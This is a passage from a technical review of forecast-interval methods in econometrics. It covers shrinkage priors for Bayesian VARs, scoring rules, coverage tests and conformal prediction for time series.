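| Minnesota, estimated scales | 7.7 | 9.9 | 18.5 | 7.4 |
| Horseshoe, one global scale | −18.8 | −7.1 | −39.4 | −39.5 |
| Horseshoe, grouped by lag | 23.6 | 40.4 | 54.3 | 41.8 |
| Spike-and-slab | −29.2 | −38.9 | −55.4 | −80.3 |

The spike-and-slab here uses a very narrow normal distribution as its spike instead of an exact zero.

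Knowledge about lags made more difference than sparsity. The ordinary horseshoe did worse than the Minnesota prior with estimated scales at every lag length shown, and the grouped horseshoe did better. The grouped horseshoe's lead of 54.3 over the benchmark means that it assigned about 40% more density to the joint outcome of all 21 series in a typical quarter, or less than 2% more per series.

The prior on the links between the errors mattered even more. Replacing the horseshoe prior used for these results with a loose normal prior lowered the best score from 54 to −17. An analyst comparing only coefficient priors could overlook this change because it concerns the joint distribution of the noise.

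The ranking also changed over time. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, the grouped horseshoe was the only sparse prior that performed about as well as the Minnesota prior with estimated scales. After the crisis, the sparse grouped priors scored much higher. Gruber and Kastner therefore also averaged the forecasts. They raised each model's previous weight to the power 0.99, so that old performance counted slightly less than recent performance. They then multiplied the result by the model's predictive density at the latest outcome and rescaled the weights to sum to one. The averaged forecast was practically never worse than the best single model.

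These results do not settle how sparse the economy is, because the same data look sparse or dense depending on the prior. Gruber and Kastner measured the sparsity of the posterior coefficients on a scale from 0, when all are equal in size, to 1, when only one is non-zero. For cross-lag coefficients in the model with four lags, sparsity was about 0.61 under the Minnesota prior with estimated scales and 0.85 to 0.92 under the grouped horseshoe.

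### When the choice of prior matters

The prior matters most when the model is large. Taveeapiradeecharoen and Arwatchanakarn compared six priors on monthly Thai inflation, using either two lags of inflation or up to 56 predictors. The table gives density scores that emphasise the tails, relative to a model with two lags and a very loose prior, and lower scores are better.

| Prior | 2 lags, 1 month ahead | 56 predictors, 1 month ahead | 2 lags, 4 months ahead | 56 predictors, 4 months ahead |
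|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 1.24 |
| Laplace | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.38 |
| Ridge (normal) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.53 |
| Spike-and-slab | 1.17 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.97 |

The choice of prior matters a great deal with 56 predictors but hardly at all with two lags. The larger model improves forecasts one month ahead but not four months ahead.

The study's point forecasts are harder to interpret. With two lags, the root mean squared error one month ahead was 0.30 times the benchmark's under the horseshoe prior but equal to the benchmark's under the Laplace prior. Yet two coefficients estimated from at least 128 months should be almost the same under both priors, and the density scores are the same.

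Taveeapiradeecharoen and Arwatchanakarn conclude that stochastic volatility generally makes forecasts of Thai inflation worse. The losses are too large to reflect extra estimation noise alone, and a fault in the estimated variances seems more likely. By January 2011, the horseshoe model with stochastic volatility had a log score about 1,070 points below the benchmark's, or roughly 20 points a month. A normal forecast with a suitable width would lose that much only if outcomes were typically about six standard deviations from its centre.

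Katz and colleagues found that priors that produce similar point forecasts can produce very different intervals. When they fitted models with too many lags to simulated series of proportions, the horseshoe and a normal prior with an estimated common scale forecast about equally well. The horseshoe's credible intervals covered the first-lag coefficients 92% of the time, while the normal prior's intervals were half as wide and covered them only 65% of the time.

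They also forecast how trading in the S&P 500 divides among 11 sectors, using a deliberately oversized model with 1,165 parameters. The root mean squared error was between 0.012 and 0.015 under four shrinkage priors and 0.036 under a normal prior on the lag coefficients with a standard deviation fixed at 1. This was a single forecast of 126 trading days, so it does not show how the ranking of the priors varies over time.

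### Where the forecast distribution can still be wrong

**The global scale in short samples.** In the earlier comparison of priors, a horseshoe with a global scale of 0.01 kept 37% of a coefficient three standard errors from zero, and with a scale of 0.1 it would keep 74%. Estimating the scale avoids an arbitrary choice but requires enough data. In Gruber and Kastner's simulations with many small coefficients, estimating the Minnesota scales increased the error in the coefficients by 3% with 50 observations but reduced it by 23% with 200.

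A normal model suits small counts badly, such as the weekly mpox cases discussed earlier. If cases follow a Poisson distribution with mean 2, a normal 95% interval with the right mean and variance runs from −0.8 to 4.8. It covers about 95% of outcomes, but all the misses are weeks with five or more cases. Fat tails mainly affect intervals at higher confidence levels. If the noise has a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a nominal 95% normal interval with the right variance covers 96% of outcomes, but a nominal 99.9% interval misses about ten times as often as it should.

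**Structural breaks.** All the VARs in this section have constant coefficients. Stochastic volatility can widen an interval after a break but does not move its centre. If the mean of a series shifts by two standard deviations, the old 95% interval covers 48% of outcomes. Without moving its centre, the interval would have to widen from ±1.96 to ±3.64 standard deviations to restore 95% coverage. Gruber and Kastner's evaluation ends just as the pandemic begins, so it does not test their models on that shock.

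No prior made up for missing lags in Katz and colleagues' simulations. Coverage of the remaining lag coefficients was between 65% and 71% under all five priors. Litterman advised including as many lags as computing power allows and letting the prior shrink the irrelevant ones.

### Software and computing time

The R package bayesianVARs implements most of the models in Gruber and Kastner's comparison. Gruber describes its options in *Shrinkage Priors for Bayesian Vectorautoregressions featuring Stochastic Volatility*. Users can choose a Minnesota prior with estimated scales, a horseshoe, a spike-and-slab or one of several related priors. They can also group the coefficients by lag, by equation or in any other way.

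The noise variance can be constant or follow stochastic volatility. The package offers two ways to model correlations between the errors. One links the errors through the ordering of the series described above, so results depend on that order. The other uses a few common factors and does not depend on the order. In both, the noise is normal given the variance, so the package has no model for counts. Its prediction function draws from the posterior predictive distribution for several horizons and computes log scores if the user supplies the later outcomes.

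A single fit is manageable, but testing a model on past data requires a new fit at every forecast date. Gruber and Kastner ran ten chains of 20,000 draws for each model in each quarter. That comes to 32 million draws per model over about 160 quarters, and they compared 90 combinations of prior and lag length.

The prior affects the running time too. In Katz and colleagues' study, one chain took about 10 minutes with a normal prior, 12 with a Laplace prior, 14 to 15 with a horseshoe and 20 with a spike-and-slab. At that speed, refitting the horseshoe model at 160 dates would take about 39 hours, even if the chains for each date ran in parallel.

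## Testing and recalibrating intervals on past forecasts

A forecaster can test any interval, whatever method produced it, by running that method on the past:

1. Go back to an earlier date and discard everything that was not yet known.
2. Choose λ or the prior, fit the model and record the interval for h periods ahead.
3. Compare the interval with the outcome. Record whether it was a hit, how wide the interval was and how far outside it any miss fell.
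4. Move on one period and repeat.

Observed coverage is the share of past intervals that contained the outcome. The forecaster has to choose which figures to use as the outcome, because official figures differ between sources and change with revisions. Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2024), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, compared intervals built around International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts with intervals from a Bayesian VAR. At the shortest horizon, the IMF-based intervals usually scored better against the IMF's own outcome data, while the VAR intervals usually scored better against OECD data.

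### Scoring an interval or a whole distribution

The interval score combines coverage and width in one number. For an interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the interval to the outcome),

where the distance is zero for a hit and lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, 2/α is 40. Suppose inflation turns out to be 3.1%. An interval from 1% to 3% narrowly misses and scores 2 + 40 × 0.1 = 6. An interval from 0.5% to 5.5% contains the outcome and scores 5, so the wide hit wins. If inflation had been 3.05%, the narrow interval would have scored 4 and won despite missing.

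The factor 2/α gives forecasters a reason to report the quantiles they believe in. For a 95% interval, the factor is 40. Raising the upper end by a small amount d adds d to the score through the extra width, but reduces the penalty by 40d when the outcome lies above the interval. The two effects balance on average when outcomes lie above the interval 2.5% of the time.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole forecast distribution. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and y is the outcome, then

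CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. With posterior draws, the CRPS is the average distance from the draws to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws. If the outcome is 1 and the forecast is normal with mean 0, the score is 0.60 for a standard deviation of 1, 0.66 for 2 and 0.73 for 0.5. For a point forecast it is simply the absolute error. It penalises outcomes far in the tails less severely than the log scores used earlier to compare Bayesian VARs.

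The probability integral transform (PIT) helps diagnose what is wrong with the forecast distributions. It is F(y), the forecast probability of a value no higher than the actual outcome, or the share of posterior draws below that outcome. If the forecast distributions are right, the PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1. Too many values near both ends mean the distributions are too narrow. For example, if the forecast standard deviation is half what it should be, 26% of values fall below 0.1 and another 26% above 0.9. Too many values near one end suggest bias.

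### How little a short record shows

With n independent forecasts, the standard error of an observed coverage of 95% is √(0.95 × 0.05/n). For 42 forecasts, the number in Craddock and colleagues' mpox study, this is 3.4 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes 475 forecasts, or almost 40 years of monthly data.

A formal test compares the number of misses with a binomial distribution, as *Generalized Dynamic Factor Models and Volatilities* (2018) does for each series in a large panel. If true coverage is 95%, the chance of five or more misses in 42 forecasts is about 6%, and the chance of six or more is below 2%. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects only when there are six or more misses. If true coverage is 88%, that happens just 39% of the time, so the test usually fails to detect the undercoverage.

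Overlapping horizons make the record even less informative, because consecutive forecast errors share shocks and their intervals tend to miss together. If each error is the sum of h independent normal shocks of equal size, the standard error of observed coverage across 42 forecasts rises from 3.4 percentage points for h = 1 to 3.8 for h = 2 and 7.6 for h = 12. Observed coverage of 85% for twelve-month forecasts would then be only 1.3 standard errors below 95%.

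### Misses that come in clusters

An interval can have the right coverage overall and still miss repeatedly in turbulent periods. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test checks for this by asking whether a miss is more likely just after another miss. *Data-Driven Risk Measurement by SV-GARCH-EVT Model* (2022) gives the calculation. Let n₀₁ be the number of times a miss follows a hit, n₁₁ the number of times a miss follows a miss, and n₀₀ and n₁₀ the corresponding counts for hits. The estimated chance of a miss is π₀ = n₀₁/(n₀₀ + n₀₁) after a hit, π₁ = n₁₁/(n₁₀ + n₁₁) after a miss, and π overall. The statistic is

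2 log { (1 − π₀)^n₀₀ π₀^n₀₁ (1 − π₁)^n₁₀ π₁^n₁₁ / [(1 − π)^(n₀₀+n₁₀) π^(n₀₁+n₁₁)] },

and the 5% test rejects independence when it exceeds 3.84.

Suppose 101 forecasts produce six misses in three pairs. The misses are clustered, even though the 94% coverage looks fine. The chance of a miss is 3% after a hit and 50% after a miss, and the statistic for independence is 10.5. *2T-POT Hawkes model for left- and right-tail conditional quantile forecasts* (2022) describes a joint test of coverage and independence that uses a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The joint statistic in this example is 10.7, which exceeds the threshold of 5.99.

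In *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025), VAR forecast intervals for interest rates often fail the independence test even when their coverage seems accurate, although the models have drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility.

The test rejects too often for forecasts more than one step ahead, because their misses are dependent even when the model is right. *Semiparametric Conditional Quantile Models for Financial Returns and Realized Volatility* (2013) suggests regressing each miss indicator on indicators from earlier, non-overlapping forecasts, with Newey–West standard errors. Pooling many series can also make misses look clustered when they are not. As *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains, a miss is mainly a sign that the series misses often, so another miss is more likely even if each series' own misses are independent.

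### Intervals from past errors

If an interval fails these tests, the forecaster can build a new one from the recorded errors. Becker and colleagues do this for IMF forecasts of growth and inflation. For each country and horizon, they take the absolute errors of the previous 11 years. The 80% interval is the new forecast plus or minus the third-largest of these errors, and the 50% interval uses their median.

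Absolute errors give a symmetric interval, which is unsuitable if the forecasts are biased. Signed errors could correct the bias, but 11 errors are too few to estimate the quantiles reliably. In Becker and colleagues' data, using signed errors sometimes made coverage about ten percentage points worse. An interval based on signed errors may also exclude the point forecast.

The quantiles change slowly because one extreme year alters only one of the 11 errors. After the pandemic, this helped the growth intervals, since moderate errors followed the huge one in 2020, but it hurt the inflation intervals, which were narrow when large errors arrived.

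### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns this practice into a procedure with a guarantee. For a lasso forecast, the split version has four steps:

1. Divide the past into two parts in time order. Choose λ and fit the lasso using only the first part.
2. Forecast each date in the second part, the calibration set, and record the n absolute errors.
3. Sort them and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Call it d.
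4. Report the new forecast ± d.

With 42 calibration errors and a 95% target, k is 41, so d is the second-largest error. The guarantee assumes that the calibration errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the 43 ranks. It is no larger than d if its rank is among the lowest 41, which happens with probability 41/43, or 95.3%. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 calibration errors.

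By the same argument, Becker and colleagues' nominal 80% interval would have only 75% coverage, because it uses the ninth-smallest of 11 errors and 9/12 is 0.75. Split conformal prediction would use the tenth-smallest.

The argument holds even if the lasso is biased or selects the wrong predictors, because the calibration errors already include the effects of shrinkage and missed signal. In simulations with independent data, *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) finds nearly exact coverage even for badly misspecified models, although better estimators give shorter intervals. But the coverage guarantee is an average over calibration sets. With 42 independent errors, the interval's true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

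The forecaster can also rescale an existing interval by dividing each past error by the half-width reported at the time, applying step 3 to these ratios and multiplying the next half-width by the result. The recalibrated interval keeps useful variation in width, such as that from a stochastic volatility model.

### Why time order breaks the guarantee

Errors from a time series are rarely exchangeable. If their standard deviation doubles after the calibration period, a 95% interval covers 67% of outcomes. Even in a stationary series, errors close together in time resemble each other, so the latest error is more likely to have some ranks than others. A calibration set therefore holds less information than its size suggests. *tsbootstrap* (2026), which presents a Python library that combines conformal methods with bootstraps for dependent data, warns that both split conformal prediction and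 the ordinary bootstrap cover too few outcomes on autoregressive series.

Qu and colleagues prove that coverage still approaches the nominal level in long samples if the series is stationary and the fitted model stabilises as data accumulate. For short samples, or after a structural break, other methods are designed to correct the interval as outcomes arrive.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the nominal level after every forecast. The interval for date t uses the 1 − α_t quantile of past errors, and the next level is

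α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ is a step size. They use γ = 0.005. With a 95% target, a miss lowers α_t by 0.00475, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.00025. Nineteen hits therefore cancel one miss.

Without any assumption about the data, the share of misses over T forecasts differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

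This result is strong for long records but uninformative for most economic data. Starting from α₁ = 0.05 with γ = 0.005, the bound for 42 forecasts is 4.5, which is uninformative because a share can never differ from its target by more than 1. Reducing the bound to one percentage point takes 19,100 forecasts.

A larger step size tightens the bound but can make some intervals infinitely wide. With γ = 0.05 and 240 forecasts, the bound is 8 points. One miss lowers α_t from 0.05 to 0.0025, and a second miss within the next 18 periods pushes it below zero, which makes the next interval infinite. The long-run guarantee relies partly on such intervals because they cannot miss.

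Daily financial data suit the method better. Gibbs and Candès forecast the volatility of 12 shares with a 90% coverage target. Adaptive intervals kept coverage over two-year windows close to the target for all 12. They show four shares for which fixed-level intervals clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods and does not require the analyst to know how fast the distribution changes.

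### Ensembles that need no split

Splitting a short sample leaves fewer observations for the lasso. Xu and Xie (2020), in *Conformal prediction for time series*, avoid this with a method called EnbPI:

1. Draw 20 to 50 bootstrap samples from blocks of consecutive dates, and fit the lasso to each.
2. For every past date, average the forecasts of the fits that did not use that date, and record the error.
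3. Average the fits' forecasts for the new date, and add lower and upper quantiles of the last T errors. Choose the pair of quantiles that gives the shortest interval with the required nominal coverage.
4. When new outcomes arrive, replace the oldest errors with the new ones. Do not refit.

Xu and Xie prove that coverage approaches the nominal level if the noise is independent, or its dependence fades, and if the fitted model converges to the true one. They give the lasso in a sparse linear model as an example. The method therefore lacks the main attraction of conformal prediction, a guarantee that holds even when the model is wrong. Their bound on the error in coverage is also loose. For independent noise and T = 240, one term alone is 2.2, and reducing it to 0.05, or five percentage points, takes about 950,000 observations.

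Updating the errors changes the interval's width but not the fitted models, so the interval's centre goes out of date if the relationship between the series changes, as *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) points out. The method also uses the same pool of errors for both calm and volatile dates. *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022) instead predicts the quantiles of the next error from recent errors.

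These refinements do not always help. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) compared methods on more than 3,000 monthly sales series, forecasting up to 12 months ahead with a 90% coverage target. Split conformal prediction with separate errors for each horizon, adaptive conformal inference and the forecasting model's own normal intervals all reached the target. EnbPI had coverage below 90%, and its sequential successor had the lowest coverage. Split conformal prediction had the best interval score, followed by the model's own intervals and then the adaptive method. All the methods used small autoregressive models with default settings, so the normal intervals were not subject to the shrinkage and selection problems of a lasso.

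The R package *conformalForecast* (2026) accepts point forecasts from any source, including a lasso. It keeps the errors for each forecast horizon separate, updates the intervals as outcomes arrive, and reports coverage, width and interval scores over time.

### Intervals for averaged models

Qu and colleagues apply conformal prediction to forecasts that average several models. Their full-sample method adds a candidate value for the next outcome to the data, refits all the models and weights, and keeps the candidate if its residual is not unusually large. Their split version fits the models and weights once, on the first half of the sample. It also works for Bayesian model averaging, taking posterior means and model probabilities from the first half and errors from the second, and it remains valid in large samples even if every model is wrong.

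Both versions were tested on simulated returns that depend weakly on infinitely many predictors, each with an autocorrelation of 0.953. Together, the predictors explain 20% of the variance in returns. The target coverage is 90%, and with 500 replications, each estimated coverage rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

| | T = 100 | T = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Models averaged | 14 | 18 |
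| Coverage | At or above 90% | Close to or above 90%, and more stable |
| Length, split against full sample | Slightly longer | Slightly longer |
| Weights estimated by regression | Noticeably longer intervals, somewhat lower coverage | Same pattern, smaller gap |

An adaptive version first divides the residuals by a volatility estimate. Its intervals were only modestly longer.

An application to US shares used 100 forecasts of the monthly return above the risk-free rate. Each forecast averaged 20 one-predictor regressions fitted to the preceding 212 months. The table gives results for the full-sample method without volatility adjustment.

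| Forecast | Mean squared error | 95% interval: coverage, length | 90% interval: coverage, length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.0016 | 95%, 0.18 | 91%, 0.15 |
| Regression weights | 0.0020 | 96%, 0.18 | 91%, 0.14 |
| Random walk | 0.0016 | 95%, 0.18 | 93%, 0.15 |

Coverage is close to nominal everywhere, but its standard error, about 2 points at the 95% level, is too large to rank the methods. The random-walk benchmark uses none of the 20 predictors and has intervals of about the same length, so good calibration is not evidence that the predictors are useful.

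### What recalibration leaves unsolved

Recalibration cannot correct intervals for coefficients, because the true values are never observed and we cannot count how often the intervals contain them. It also cannot guarantee 95% coverage at each date. Xu and Xie compare this to a doctor whose blood-pressure intervals have the right coverage on average over patients of all ages but not for the patient in the room. Even with exchangeable data, no method can guarantee coverage for every value of the predictors without further assumptions.

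In the earlier lasso example with five shrunken coefficients, recalibration widens the usual interval from ± 2.01 to ± 2.19, which raises overall coverage from 93% to 95%. When all five predictors are one standard deviation above their means, coverage rises only from 84% to 88%, because the forecast is still too low by 1.

### Comparisons on the same forecasts

No published study appears to have tested de-biased, Bayesian, bootstrap and conformal intervals on the same forecasts. Studies that include de-biased intervals, such as *Confidence intervals for parameters in high-dimensional sparse vector autoregression* and *Posterior contraction and uncertainty quantification for the multivariate spike-and-slab LASSO* (2022), compare them with bootstrap intervals for model parameters.

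The closest comparison of prediction intervals holds out patients rather than dates. In *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, Fong and Holmes (2021) predicted disease progression for the 442 diabetes patients in Park and Casella's example, holding out 30% of them in each of 50 random splits and aiming for 80% coverage. Their conformal Bayes method keeps a candidate outcome unless its posterior predictive density is unusually low compared with those of the observed outcomes. It reweights the posterior draws instead of refitting the model.

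| Method | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, Laplace prior | 80.6% | 1.84 |
| Bayesian, Laplace prior, noise prior far too tight | 56.3% | 1.14 |
| Conformal Bayes, either noise prior | 81% | 1.87 |
| Split conformal lasso | 81.6% | 1.95 |
| Full conformal lasso | 80.8% | 1.86 |

With a reasonable prior, the Bayesian intervals were the shortest and needed no correction. With the bad prior they failed badly, while conformal Bayes performed almost as well as before. Split conformal prediction is simpler than the full version, but its intervals were about 5% longer.

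The closest comparison for time series is by Becker and colleagues, who put two kinds of interval around forecasts from the same two-variable Bayesian VAR, one based on its forecast distribution and the other on its past errors. Between 2013 and 2023, coverage for both was generally close to the nominal 50% and 80%, and their scores for inflation were similar. They also tested the IMF-based intervals against these two and an autoregression. Differences were significant in only four of 24 tests, all favouring the IMF-based intervals for growth at the longer horizons. Eleven years of outcomes give such tests little power, so the other 20 results do not show that the methods are equally good.
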